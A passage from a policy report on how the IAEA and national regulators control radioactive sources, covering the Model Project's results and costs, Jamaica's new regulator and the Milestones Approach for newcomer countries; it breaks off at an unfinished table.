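In 2010, the University of Delhi auctioned an old irradiator that it had not used for about 25 years. Scrap workers in the Mayapuri district took apart its cobalt-60 source, and one of them died. India had nuclear power plants and a specialised regulator by then, but the university had bought the machine before India set up that regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, in 1983. Of these cases, this one comes closest to technology arriving before its regulator, although the board had 27 years to find the machine.

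Rich countries lose sources as well. The foreword to the IAEA's *National Infrastructures for Radiation Safety*, the proceedings of a 2003 conference, acknowledges that hundreds have gone missing in the United States and the European Union despite good regulation. In January 2023 a caesium-137 capsule about eight millimetres long fell out of a mining company's gauge during a truck journey of about 1,400 kilometres across Western Australia. Workers noticed the loss when they unpacked the gauge in Perth. The authorities warned the public, and searchers with radiation detectors found the capsule beside the road on 1 February.

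Australian regulation did not stop the capsule from falling out, but it meant that somebody checked the gauge, knew what was missing and had an authority to call, so the search began within days. In Goiânia, nobody looked for the source until people were dying from it. The Australian capsule was also far weaker and fell on an empty road, so good regulation was only part of why nobody was hurt.

### What the incident figures measure

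The IAEA keeps an Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states can report nuclear or other radioactive material that has escaped regulatory control. It held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), nearly 8% probably involved trafficking or malicious use, 68% probably did not, and the intent behind the rest is unknown. Only 14% involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Many of that 68% are cases like those above, in which someone dumped a source or it ended up in scrap metal.

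The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts, about 400 of them during authorised transport. In more than 59% of the transport thefts, the material is still missing. States reported 236 incidents of all kinds in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the increase came from late reports of earlier events. The average since 2007 is about 180 a year.

These numbers are a poor guide to how many sources are missing, or where. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 states reported anything in 2025. Some of the other 111 presumably had nothing to report, while others may not have looked. A country that improves its inventory will discover more losses and may appear to be getting worse. In 1986 Brazil would have had nothing to report about Goiânia, because CNEN did not know that the machine was out of regulatory control.

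Deaths are harder to overlook, though doctors can misdiagnose those too. The IAEA's 1988 article *Radiation sources* lists the fatal radiation accidents reported since 1945, excluding patients and people exposed outside the Chernobyl plant. Nineteen of the dead were members of the public, and 17 of them died because of lost or removed sources in Mexico, Algeria, Morocco and Brazil. This is decent evidence that lost sources caused most bystander deaths in radiation accidents, and that poorer countries suffered most of the known harm. It is much weaker evidence about the role of regulation, because poverty also affects how many people collect scrap, whether they can read a warning label and how soon they see a doctor.

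A more basic limitation of the case studies is that investigators went to Goiânia and Samut Prakan because people had died there. An investigator who starts from a death will nearly always find some control that failed. More than 10,000 radiotherapy machines were in use worldwide in the early 2000s, and nobody has counted how many clinics closed under equally weak supervision and disposed of their sources without harming anyone. The accidents show convincingly how a source gets from a hospital to a junkyard, but a government cannot use them to estimate how often this will happen or how many deaths it would prevent by hiring another ten inspectors.

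The accidents in Goiânia and Bangkok count against checking regulation only once, when the equipment arrives. Both machines started out in licensed hospitals in countries with a nuclear authority, and both became dangerous after they were no longer used to treat patients. A country could pass every test on the day of delivery and still have a similar accident 15 or 30 years later.

### The Code of Conduct

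The collapse of the Soviet Union created orphan sources in a different way, because the state that had kept track of them ceased to exist. Lithuania's mechanisms for radiation protection were "virtually non-existent" when it became independent, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2006). In Estonia in 1994 a man took a caesium source home from a poorly guarded waste store and died. In Georgia in 1997 soldiers at the Lilo training centre developed radiation burns from sources that the Soviet army had left behind. Estonia and Georgia had inherited an old technology without the people and records that had controlled it.

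These accidents, and others in Brazil and elsewhere, led governments at a 1998 conference in Dijon to call for stronger international action. The IAEA produced the first Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources in 2000. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments also worried that terrorists might use ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material, and the IAEA's Board approved a stronger version of the code in 2003.

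Several of the revised Code's provisions address the failures seen in Goiânia and Samut Prakan. It says each state should have a regulatory body with the power to inspect and enforce, and a national register that covers at least category 1 and 2 sources. Such a register was still not an international requirement when the IAEA reported on the Thai accident in 2002. The Code also says states should make arrangements for sources that are no longer in use, and allow manufacturers to take them back where national law permits.

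The Code also provides that, before allowing the export of a category 1 or 2 source, a government should satisfy itself, as far as practicable, that the buyer is authorised and that the receiving country has the staff, resources and regulatory structure to manage the source safely. This provision extends the link between access and safety capacity to commercial sales, which aid conditions cannot cover, such as the one that equipped the clinic in Goiânia. It does not apply to the many sources that countries imported before 2003.

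The Code is not legally binding. Well over a hundred governments have told the IAEA in writing that they will work towards following it, but they face no penalty if they do not. The IAEA can, however, withhold a source from a country it assists.

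## Making radiation regulation a condition of assistance

The IAEA has helped its members with radiation protection since the mid-1960s. For about twenty years it answered individual requests without considering whether the country had adequate rules or inspectors of its own. In 1984 it began sending Radiation Protection Advisory Teams, groups of experts who assessed a country's arrangements, briefed senior officials and left recommendations. By 1994 the teams had visited 64 of the 78 countries that were receiving IAEA assistance. The IAEA also provided $23.5 million for training, experts and equipment between 1989 and 1993.

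In 1993 an IAEA survey found that at least 52 countries in the agency's programme still lacked an adequate system of radiation protection, although advisory teams had already visited most of them (IAEA Bulletin, 1999). Paulo Barretto, who ran one of the IAEA's technical cooperation divisions, called this "a shocking discovery" at a 2003 conference in Rabat, whose proceedings the IAEA published. Governments had often ignored the teams' recommendations. Many were short of money and trained people, and nothing in Barretto's account suggests that governments faced any consequences for ignoring the advice.

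### Profiles, plans and milestones

The IAEA hired two consultants to find a better approach. They designed what became the Model Project on Upgrading Radiation Protection Infrastructure. The IAEA would approach governments rather than wait for requests, agree a multi-year plan with each, and appoint managers who worked only on the project. The consultants also proposed that the IAEA withhold projects from countries that could not use radiation safely.

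IAEA accounts date the project to either 1994, when it began, or 1996, when it expanded. The Secretariat proposed the project to the Board's technical cooperation committee in October 1993, and work began in January 1994 with six countries. The IAEA expected to take on five or six a year, and would have needed about a decade to reach all 52. In 1995 it drew up plans to go faster, and in 1996 it invited every member state with known weaknesses to ask for help. More than 50 responded, and most of the original participants count 1996 as the year they joined. Another 29 countries had asked to join by the end of 2000, and the total reached 91 in 2004. The IAEA had planned for the project to last five years, but extended it twice and ended it in 2004.

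For each country, IAEA staff compiled a profile from mission reports, official letters and the agency's own databases. Mrabit, O'Donnell and Nogueira de Oliveira, in *A Proactive Approach for Improving Radiation Safety*, describe how the staff then compared the profile with the Basic Safety Standards, the international radiation protection requirements that the IAEA issues with other bodies. The gaps became a work plan, which listed the government's tasks and the IAEA's tasks with a timetable for both. Every plan had five milestones:

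1. **Regulation:** a radiation law and detailed regulations, a regulatory body with legal powers, an inventory of the country's sources, and a working system for licensing and inspecting them.
2. **Workers:** measurement of the doses that individual workers receive, checks on radiation levels in the workplace, and proper records.
3. **Patients:** control of doses and quality checks in diagnostic X-rays, radiotherapy and nuclear medicine.
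4. **The public:** safe disposal of radioactive waste, control of consumer products that contain radioactive substances, and environmental monitoring.
5. **Emergencies:** plans for radiation accidents, and the people and equipment to carry them out.

The other four depend heavily on the first. A hospital may measure its patients' doses well, but without a regulator nobody will make other hospitals do the same. Every plan therefore gave priority to identifying and licensing the country's radiation sources, and the IAEA gave every country the same software to keep its inventory.

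Work on a plan started only after the government had officially approved it. The government had to appoint a national coordinator senior enough to make decisions, and to put its own staff and money into the agreed activities. It also committed to having a law, a regulatory body able to inspect and enforce, sufficient resources, and enough trained staff. But governments that fell years behind on these commitments stayed in the project.

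To compare countries, the IAEA divided the milestones into smaller items and graded each from 0 to 3. A country got 0 if it did not meet the criterion, 1 if it partly met it, 2 if it partly met it and was carrying out a plan to improve, and 3 if it fully met it. A country with a sound law and no inspections might get 3 for legislation and 0 for inspection. A country could also move from 1 to 2 by starting to carry out a plan, before anyone was safer. The IAEA was still validating the scale around the time the project ended, so most of the published results are percentages of countries that had a law, a regulator and so on.

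### The Conditions for Assistance

The Model Project differed most from the advisory teams in its "Conditions for Assistance", which IAEA accounts describe in two ways. According to Barretto, the consultants proposed that the IAEA approve no further projects involving ionising radiation for a country whose safety was inadequate for its existing nuclear applications. The 2006 IAEA Bulletin describes a narrower rule, under which the IAEA would approve the purchase of radiation sources only for countries that could show, when they asked, adequate safety for the technology they wanted.

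These could lead to different decisions. A country might have forty badly controlled factory gauges but a new cancer hospital with a physicist, a thick-walled treatment room and a competent inspector. The gauges could keep the hospital from getting its cobalt machine under the consultants' version, but the hospital would probably get it under the narrower rule. That is better for the patients, and an official in Vienna can judge one technology more easily than a whole country. But it gives the government less reason to find the gauges.

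A condition by itself would have been hardest on the countries least able to meet it. The Model Project also gave countries help in meeting it, including legal drafting, training and visits by experts. Khammar Mrabit, the project's technical officer, told the IAEA conference that all participating countries wanted to comply, because the Board approved radioactive materials only for countries able to handle them safely. But a delegate from Cameroon, which had joined in 1996, said that policy makers there did not see radiation protection as a high priority and that the national budget gave it little or nothing. They may both be right, because the condition puts pressure on the ministry that wants the equipment, while inspectors' salaries depend on a finance ministry that may not care about getting it.

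Barretto's review covers ten years of delays, staff shortages and political upheaval but mentions no purchase that the IAEA refused or postponed. Mrabit and colleagues report none, and neither does the Bulletin. Officials may have held requests back informally, by telling a ministry to come back when it had a regulator, which would leave no refusals to count. They may also have been lenient. Barretto did complain that the IAEA's enforcement of "government commitment", which he called a hallmark of the original concept, had weakened with time. That complaint concerns the work plans more than the purchases, but an agency that had become less strict about one may not have been strict about the other. Without figures on requests held up or turned down, it is impossible to say how much of the progress came from the condition and how much from the help.

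### Results by 2004

By the end of June 2004 the IAEA had results for 87 of the 91 countries; the other four had joined too recently. More than 80% had passed a law that complied with the Basic Safety Standards or were close to doing so. More than 75% had regulations for the most hazardous uses, and more than 70% had an inventory that covered their major sources. The figures were lower for measures that cost money every year or give a regulator real power. About 65% had an effectively independent regulatory body with proper powers, 60% had enough qualified staff, and only "more than half" had a working inspection system.

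Mrabit and colleagues conclude that about 60% of the countries, or roughly 52, had completed everything under the first milestone, a result "much lower than originally expected". The other 35 had not, although the planners had thought five years would be enough.

Their explanation starts with slow legislatures and unstable institutions. Barretto says the designers "grossly underestimated" how hard it would be to get laws and regulations through. The IAEA could send a lawyer to help draft a law, but it could not make a parliament vote on it. A change of government or project staff sometimes sent a country back to the first steps. Budgets were tight, and qualified staff kept leaving. Agencies' responsibilities often overlapped, regulators lacked independence, and many had no written procedures for licensing and inspection.

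Even 60% is probably too high. If only a little more than half of the countries had working inspections, then no more than that can have completed a milestone that includes inspections, and fewer if some of those countries lacked other requirements. Preliminary grades that Yemen's delegate, M. Bahran, showed in Rabat in 2003 were lower. Only about 45% of countries outside West Asia did well on inspection, and about 30% did well on enforcement, both in West Asia and in the other regions combined. A regulator that cannot enforce its rules may end up like Thailand's before the Samut Prakan accident, which knew about unlicensed sources and left them where they were.

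The IAEA's 1999 claim has the same problem. Barretto wrote in the IAEA Bulletin that year that about 70% of the participants had achieved at least the first milestone, but the figures he presented four years later, in the table below, show that only about a third of the countries had regulations in 1999, and a third had a system for licensing and inspection.

| Share of the first 52 countries with each element in place | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 |
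|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation law | 67% | 77% | 88% |
| Regulations | 36% | 42% | 71% |
| Regulatory body | 65% | 77% | 85% |
| System for notification, licensing, inspection and enforcement | 33% | 50% | 63% |
| Workplace monitoring | 50% | 56% | 58% |
| Patient protection in radiotherapy | 44% | 52% | 55% |
| Emergency response plan | 13% | 19% | 30% |

The IAEA designed, ran and evaluated the project, and on both occasions its summaries were more favourable than its detailed figures. It did send teams of outside experts and its own officers to check about 50 of the countries. But C. Schandorf of the Ghana Atomic Energy Commission, who reported on these visits in Rabat, said that the usual three working days were too short to verify what national officials had told the team and to watch inspections. To the IAEA's credit, its own staff published the disappointing result for 2004 and the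 reasons for it.

Barretto thought that progress had reached a plateau and recommended ending the project. The table supports the idea of a plateau for workplace monitoring and radiotherapy, but not for regulation. The share of countries with regulations rose by 29 percentage points between 2001 and 2003, after rising by only 6 in the previous two years. Laws take years to pass, so a project that works through them will show much of its benefit late. Barretto was probably right that the countries furthest behind were unlikely to catch up in another year or so, and he may have been thinking mainly of them.

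The change was still large, most strikingly in West Asia. The IAEA credited two of the nine participants there with a national regulatory body in 1999, and eight in 2003. According to Bahran, Yemen had no radiation protection system before it joined in 1996 and was among the region's best performers by 2003, though he belonged to Yemen's atomic energy commission and was partly reporting on his own work. Barretto claimed more progress in ten years than in the previous forty, and attributed it to governments' commitment. More money must have helped too, since annual spending on radiation protection doubled from $3.5 million before 1994 to $7 million in 1998. The IAEA had invited every country with known weaknesses, so there was no similar group outside the project for comparison.

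Countries made the least progress on protecting patients, protecting the public and preparing for emergencies. In 2004 most still had to carry out much of the work under those three milestones. Only 15 of the first 52 countries had a working emergency plan in 2003, and none of the 17 African countries did. Barretto lists serious radiation accidents in six countries during the project, and five of those countries (Bolivia, Costa Rica, Georgia, Ghana and Panama) were among the original participants.

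### What it cost

The IAEA spent more than $43.3 million on the Model Project, or about $0.48 million for each of the 91 countries, over as much as ten years. In 2024, the average country received almost twice that from all IAEA technical cooperation, though a euro in 2024 bought less than a dollar did in the 1990s. The Model Project looks like a very cheap way to help a country regulate a radiotherapy machine, compared with the price of the machine.

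That figure is a poor basis for a budget because it leaves out other regional and national projects that, according to a footnote in the Bulletin, supported the same aims. Their cost may have been substantial. The IAEA spent more than $54 million on radiation protection in developing countries from 1989 to 1998, while Barretto in 1999 put the cost of the Model Project at more than $15 million.

The total also leaves out what governments spent themselves. About 23,000 people had been trained by 2003. The IAEA trained about 4,800 of them through the project, and the rest took courses that countries organised on their own. Governments also had to pay their inspectors' salaries every year.

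The 91 countries in the average also differed widely. Some took part for most of a decade and others for a year or two. China, Hungary and Turkey joined in 2001, in a group that seemed to have more developed systems already. Dividing the money by the roughly 52 countries that the IAEA says reached the first milestone gives about $0.83 million per success, but this is no better an estimate of the cost, since some of them would have reached it anyway and the money also paid for work on the other milestones. A planner could reasonably conclude that outside help costs around a million dollars per country, and that the government's own costs are larger and ongoing.

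### The clearance rule today

The condition still applies, although the project has ended. Mroz, Reber and colleagues write in *Why an Effective National Regulatory Infrastructure Is Essential* that, under a resolution of its Board of Governors, the IAEA supplies radiation sources only to countries with a functioning regulatory system consistent with the agency's safety standards.

The IAEA now keeps the country profiles in an online database. According to the IAEA's *Radiation Safety Information Management System (RASIMS)*, national officials enter the information, a government-appointed coordinator endorses it, and an IAEA technical officer reviews it. The database's first five subject areas are the five milestones, and the IAEA has added two more, training and transport. IAEA staff consult the entries when developing, approving and carrying out projects.

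The IAEA will not approve the purchase of a radioactive source if the country's safety infrastructure is inadequate or its entries in the database are missing or out of date. The hospital or laboratory must also confirm that it meets national requirements, including any licence for radioactive material. IAEA staff explained these conditions in *Webinar Series for new CPs, NLOs/NLAs* (2021), a training session for the people who run projects in their own countries.

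Because missing information counts as a failure, a government cannot get a source by declining to look at its own weaknesses. But the information comes from the country that wants the source. The IAEA officer can compare it with visiting experts' findings, which may be years old. Outsiders cannot check it, since the database is password-protected and each country sees only its own entries. A donor that pays for a hospital's machine therefore has to trust the IAEA's judgement that the country is ready for it.

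The rule's exact scope is also unclear. The term used in the webinar is *radioactive* sources, meaning equipment with radioactive material inside. Mroz and colleagues write of *radiation* sources, which in the IAEA's usage can include X-ray machines and accelerators. The difference matters for Rays of Hope, which has been supplying linear accelerators, because under the webinar's wording a country could receive one without passing the test. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), the agency helps regulators in these projects finish their regulations and checks equipment and procedures against its standards. But this is a weaker safeguard than withholding the machine until the regulator has caught up.

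The IAEA has all of this leverage before delivery. Ownership passes to the recipient when the equipment clears customs, and the recipient then pays for its operation, maintenance, storage and disposal. If control lapses years later, as it did in Goiânia, the IAEA can refuse to supply the country's next source, but that threat has no force if the country does not want another one.

### The Regulatory Infrastructure Development Projects

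The Model Project's closest successors are the Regulatory Infrastructure Development Projects, which help countries write regulations, train inspectors and set up licensing. They cover the security of radioactive material as well as safety. After similar projects in Afghanistan in 2013 and in North Africa and the Middle East from 2014 to 2016, the IAEA began one with 13 African countries in 2017. The second phase included 37 countries, nine of which did not belong to the IAEA at the time, according to the IAEA's *37 Countries in Africa to Benefit from Strengthened Regulatory Infrastructure*. The agency cannot use the prospect of a technical cooperation project to persuade non-members, so it relies on help alone in those countries.

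The United States, Canada and France paid for the African project, and Australia, Canada and the United States are paying for a newer one in Asia and the Pacific. So some donors will pay for regulators as well as cancer centres, probably because they fear that terrorists will get hold of a poorly guarded radioactive source. This works well for the recipient countries as long as the fear lasts, but the work depends on a handful of governments.

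The IAEA reports that 72 countries in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean took part in 2024. Representatives of another 17 came to Vienna that December to start the Asia and Pacific project. The African results are concrete but modest for a project of that size. Two countries set up a regulatory body, three adopted new regulations, three established processes for licensing and inspection, and 16 received comprehensive training for their regulatory staff. For Latin America, the IAEA relies on a survey that 11 countries answered. Almost 78% of respondents, probably seven out of nine, said they had fully or significantly improved their regulatory systems. All of them rated the support effective or very effective, but they may have been generous because the help was free and they would want more of it.

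The 72 countries and the 17 newcomers add up to 89, almost the same as the 91 in the Model Project, but the participants have changed in twenty years. Half of the Model Project's members were in Europe and Asia, and the newer projects reach small states and non-members that it never included. Some countries take part partly to teach, including Kenya and Morocco, which the IAEA chose to share their experience with the rest of Africa. The total shows how many countries want help but is a poor measure of how many have inadequate regulation. The database could give a much better count, but it is not public.

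The information the IAEA does publish suggests that the old weaknesses persist. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) says that the agency's expert reviews still find that regulators need more independence, more capacity, and proper regulations and licensing processes. These are much the same problems that held countries back in 2004, although the reviews also cover richer states with nuclear power plants. Fixing them can take many years. Benin joined the Model Project in 2003, and was among the countries that needed help to establish a regulatory authority under the African project that began in 2017. In Malawi, at least, help from the same African project came before the country received a linear accelerator through Rays of Hope.

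## How non-binding safety standards enter national law

The IAEA can withhold a radiation source from a country it assists, but it cannot write that country's rules. Its safety standards are recommendations for most purposes. A government that signs an agreement to receive assistance must follow them, but only for the assisted work. To make the standards binding on every hospital and factory, the government has to put them into national law.

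### What a government signs

The standards come in three layers. Safety Fundamentals state principles, Safety Requirements set out what must be in place, and Safety Guides recommend ways to do it. Requirements use "shall" and guides use "should", according to *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a page from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR. A country can depart from a guide if it has an equivalent measure.

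Tonhauser, then head of the IAEA's nuclear and treaty law section, describes in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (2009) how the agency produces its safety standards. Committees of national experts agree on each text by consensus, and the Board of Governors approves the top two layers of standards. Any member state can nominate experts if it pays their costs. The committees work only in English and without lawyers, so someone still has to turn the standards into law.

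Governments must follow IAEA safety standards in operations the agency assists, but the standards are otherwise advisory, as ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames explain in *International law and nuclear energy*. Article III of the IAEA Statute authorises the agency "to provide for the application of these standards to its own operations" and to operations that use what it supplies. The IAEA has an internal regulator for its own radiation work. Ten senior regulators from countries including Brazil, Qatar and Zimbabwe have examined that work at Grossi's request, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*.

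Under the IAEA's *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979), a government must conclude an agreement before it receives any technical assistance. In Article II of the standard text, the IAEA's *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance*, the government promises to apply the agency's safety standards "to the operations making use of the technical assistance". The promise covers the standards "as they may be revised from time to time", so a government that signed in the 1980s also agreed to follow standards that the IAEA wrote decades later. The IAEA (2024) listed 146 states with such agreements in November 2024.

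The duties that come with the standards date from *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960), which gave governments considerable discretion. A state could keep its own safety rules if the IAEA judged them equally effective, and very small amounts of radioactive material were exempt. Otherwise, the state had to report every year on excessive doses and radioactive waste, and notify the IAEA of a major incident within 48 hours. The agency could inspect the more hazardous operations up to twice a year. It revised these measures in 1976, and the standard agreement refers to the revised version.

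The agreement sets no penalty for breaking safety standards. It provides only that disputes about its meaning go to three arbitrators if negotiation fails. The Statute is much stricter about what it calls Agency projects. It allows the IAEA to stop assistance and take back equipment, and it requires the Board to report any breach of the prescribed safety measures to all member states, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The member states can also suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote.

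On paper, a hospital's failure to follow dose limits could come before the Security Council. The drafters presumably had bomb material in mind, since the same paragraph covers military use. A government could argue that these powers do not apply to an ordinary hospital project, because the standard agreement mentions that part of the Statute only in connection with safeguards. The IAEA could reply that it adopted the 1960 measures partly to carry out the same article. Nobody has had much reason to settle this, because the agency does not use its inspections to check safety and so has no inspectors' findings on safety to act on.

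The agreement's narrow coverage is probably a bigger weakness than its lack of penalties. The agreement applies to a cobalt machine supplied by the IAEA, but not to an X-ray clinic nearby or a gauge that a factory bought itself.

Other international rules cover some of what the agreement misses. The bodies that govern air and sea transport have built the IAEA's transport regulations into their own requirements, as have European road and rail agreements. A ship may therefore have to carry a radioactive source in packaging that meets those regulations, even to a country with no radiation law. Once the source is unloaded, only national law can require anyone to look after it.

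### How the IAEA helps with drafting

A country usually needs both an act of parliament, which creates the regulatory body and gives it powers, and regulations, which set out details such as dose limits and what a hospital must show to get a licence. Parliament normally lets a minister or the regulator issue the regulations, which makes them easier to update.

The IAEA offers states legislative assistance in drafting a nuclear act. This assistance covers safety, security, safeguards and liability for nuclear damage. Its lawyers begin by explaining the relevant treaties to ministers, officials and members of parliament. They hold workshops on nuclear law, comment on the draft in writing and may go through it with the government at a review meeting. More than 100 states had received drafting help by 2009, according to Tonhauser. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IAEA commented on the laws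 or draft laws of 13 states and held ten review meetings.

The agency also trains people to draft laws and regulations themselves. In 2011 it set up the Nuclear Law Institute, a course of about two weeks mainly for lawyers. The 2024 course had 64 participants from 59 countries. At the School of Drafting Regulations, which began as a workshop in 2010, regulators work on their own country's text, using the standards and a set of IAEA model regulations. At one two-week session for Europe and Central Asia, the IAEA expected the 36 participants to leave with an advanced draft.

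The government decides what happens next. After attending a school, Boster Dearson Siwila, the head of Zambia's radiation regulator, said he would call a meeting of interested parties and then submit the draft to the Ministry of Justice. The IAEA cannot speed up either step, and the planners of the Model Project badly underestimated how long such steps take.

A country may also have to revise a law it recently passed. Seychelles adopted its first radiation safety act in 2014, sent officials to the school in 2016, and then amended the act to match international standards. Getting comments before the vote would have been simpler, but the officials did have an existing act to work from, even if it was imperfect.

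### Jamaica's ten years

Jamaica had operated a small research reactor for decades, and its hospitals and factories used radiation, but it had no independent regulator. In July 2015, Parliament passed the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Act, which the IAEA had helped prepare, and it took effect that August. The act provided for a Hazardous Substances Regulatory Authority and an appeals tribunal, according to a summary in the UN Environment Programme's law database, *Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Act, 2015* (2015).

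The government set up the authority in December 2016, and it began work in September 2017, still without regulations to enforce. Jamaican experts had attended the drafting school in 2016, and in February 2019 an IAEA expert spent a week with the authority's staff on the gaps identified using the agency's database. In March and April, a mission organised with Canada's nuclear regulator helped design the procedures for licensing, inspection and enforcement. Jamaica approved its regulations in August 2019, four years after the act took effect.

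One hospital's experience shows how the new law could delay access to the technology. The University Hospital of the West Indies had closed its nuclear medicine department in 2002 and was reopening it with IAEA help. It needed a radioactive source to calibrate the equipment but could not import one without the authority's approval, and in early 2019 the authority was still completing its approval procedures. The IAEA rightly describes this as the system working properly, but does not mention how long patients waited.

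By the time Jamaica's nuclear regulator officially launched in October 2020, the IAEA had supported it through eight projects, sent nine expert missions, trained eleven regulators and supplied equipment, according to the agency's *Jamaica Launches Independent Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards Regulatory Body*.

More than three years later, in February 2024, the authority's director general, Cliff Riley, said that only about 39% of the Jamaican organisations using radiation had a licence, as reported in *HSRA Urges Regulatory Compliance by Facilities Utilising Ionising Radiation Resources* from Jamaica's Ministry of Industry, Investment and Commerce. Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle, because registration costs 25,000 to 50,000 dollars, presumably Jamaican (at most a few hundred US dollars), while the maximum fine is 3 million.

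By April 2025 the share had passed 50%, out of a little over 500 facilities. Jamaica's Ministry of Industry, Investment and Commerce, in *HSRA Urges Users of Ionising Radiation to Obtain Official Authorisation*, gave figures by sector:

| Sector | Share authorised, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Import and export brokers | More than 96% |
| Medical diagnostics | About 84% |
| Industry | About 83% |
| Dentistry | 26% |
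| Veterinary practice | 25% |

Riley wanted at least 87% across all sectors by 2027 and said the authority would start prosecuting people who openly disregarded the law. That was more than five years after the regulations took effect, and a dentist who had ignored them until then had apparently risked very little.

The sector figures are more encouraging than the total. If the other users were authorised at about the same rate as medical diagnostics, dentists and vets would make up at least half of all facilities and more than four fifths of the unauthorised ones. Most of them presumably use X-ray machines, which produce no radiation when switched off, so dismantling one for scrap would not cause an accident like the one in Goiânia. The unauthorised 17% of industrial facilities are a greater worry, because some may have gauges containing radioactive sources.

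Jamaica's law came well before its enforcement, by nearly a decade for some users. But the authority seems to have dealt first with hospitals and industry, where it could prevent the most harm. Without the act, there would have been no percentage to embarrass Riley, and the authority could hardly have prosecuted anyone.

### Does the borrowed law fit?

A small state that copies an international text may take on duties it cannot carry out. Jamaica's act covers safety, security, safeguards and liability for nuclear damage, though the country's only reactor has a power of 20 kilowatts, about the same as ten electric kettles. Most of these provisions do no harm if they go unused. But some duties, such as reviewing licence applications, need staff every week, which is a problem if a country has only a handful of qualified people. Hildegarde Vandenhove, who directed the IAEA's radiation safety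 division, acknowledged part of this in July 2024, saying that the main challenges, especially for low- and middle-income countries, were in implementing the standards (IAEA, 2024).

The agency's main answer is the graded approach, which makes rules and inspections proportionate to the hazard. Tokai University (2025) lecture slides on the IAEA standards state that every facility needs a safety assessment "consistent with a graded approach". A radiotherapy department would have to submit detailed shielding calculations, while a dentist might only have to register the X-ray machine and show that it works properly. The idea is much older than the current standards, since the 1960 measures already exempted small quantities and reserved routine inspections for larger hazards.

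This answers the complaint that the standards demand too much of a dentist well, but it helps less with the fixed costs of regulation. Even a country with twenty radiation sources needs a law, an inventory and an inspector who does not work for the hospital. The approach also requires regulators to judge which hazards deserve less attention, and a new regulator may find it easier to follow a long checklist than to justify leaving items out.

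Riley used the same term differently. He said that Jamaica's authority took "a graded approach", so facilities did not need to have everything perfect when they applied, and staff would help them improve. This describes patience with applicants, whereas the IAEA's graded approach is based on hazard. Patience makes sense for a dentist who is missing a few documents, but the IAEA's approach would call for a much earlier visit to a factory with an unlicensed source.

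Advisers who help draft a law could also favour their own legal tradition. A lawyer trained in an English-speaking common-law country may expect an independent agency with broad powers to make rules, while a French-speaking government may be used to ministerial decrees under a detailed code. An act that looks normal to the adviser could fit badly with the country's courts and ministries. The standards are drafted only in English, which makes this worry reasonable but does not show that any particular country ended up with an unsuitable law.

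To address the language problem, the IAEA ran a nuclear law workshop for French-speaking African countries in Abidjan in 2024 and has been translating its nuclear law course into French and Spanish. But translation doesn't change the legal model behind the text, so advisers from similar countries may help more. Jamaican legal drafters have worked in other Caribbean states, and an official from Seychelles praised the school's facilitators from developing countries.

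### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments can also make safety a treaty obligation, but they have done so cautiously. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, they adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping in an emergency (Flakus and Johnson, 1998, *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*). A treaty on how safely a country runs its own power plants took until 1994.

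The Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges its parties to take the legal and regulatory steps needed to keep their nuclear power plants safe. Each party reports on what it has done, and the others send questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting, normally held every three years. The convention sets no fines, and no inspectors check the reports. A government that neglects its regulator risks uncomfortable questions from experts at the review meeting, which probably matters more to the regulator's staff than to the finance minister.

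The convention applies only to land-based civil nuclear power plants, so it would not cover Jamaica's dentists, a hospital's cobalt machine or even the country's research reactor. The non-binding standards have more practical force in those cases, because a government that wants another radioactive source from the IAEA has to show that it regulates the ones it already has.

Tonhauser goes further and argues that non-binding texts sometimes do better than treaties. By 2009, 94 states had made a political commitment to the 2003 Code of Conduct on radioactive sources, while only ten had joined the convention over the same period. The comparison is unfair because the convention had been open for nine years when the count began, and it is of little interest to a country without a power plant. Writing a letter of support is also much easier than ratifying a treaty. The figures show that governments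 will readily endorse a text that does not bind them, but they do not measure compliance. Jamaica could begin to find out how many dentists would comply only after it had passed its act, set up its regulator and approved its regulations.

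## The Milestones Approach for countries building a first reactor

The IAEA does not supply power reactors. Governments buy those from foreign companies, sometimes with a loan from the seller's government. So, unlike with radiation sources, the agency has little to withhold from a newcomer country, meaning one that is preparing or building its first nuclear power plant. It offers advice instead, chiefly through the Milestones Approach, a method it published in 2007 and revised in 2015 and 2024. (The Model Project's five milestones, which concerned radiation in places such as hospitals and factories, are separate.)

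### Three phases and 19 issues

The current guide, the IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024), divides the preparation into three phases. In Phase 1 the country considers whether it wants nuclear power. A coordinating group from the ministries and other bodies involved writes a report on what a programme would require, and the government decides whether to commit. In Phase 2 the country passes the laws, sets up the institutions and studies the site, until it is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract. Phase 3 runs from the contract to the point where the plant is ready to operate. The IAEA expects the three phases to take at least 10 to 15 years for a large reactor. The country's commitment then lasts about a century, including dismantling the plant and disposing of the waste.

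At each milestone the country checks its progress on 19 issues. Nine of them mostly concern rules and protection:

- legal framework: a nuclear law, the relevant treaties, and changes to other laws that affect the plant
- regulatory framework: an independent regulatory body, its regulations and its licensing system
- nuclear safety: an understanding, in every organisation involved, of what safe operation demands
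- radiation protection: limits and monitoring for workers and the public
- safeguards: a national system that accounts for nuclear material and reports to the IAEA
- nuclear security: measures based on an assessment of likely attackers
- emergency preparedness: plans and trained responders on and off the site
- environmental protection: an assessment of what the plant will do to its surroundings
- radioactive waste: somewhere to put it and money to pay for it

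The other ten are national position (roughly, whether the government is committed), management, funding and financing, the electrical grid, human resources, stakeholder engagement, the site, the fuel cycle, industrial involvement and procurement.

The regulatory framework shows best why the order matters.

| By the end of | The country should be ready to | Its regulatory body should |
|---|---|---|
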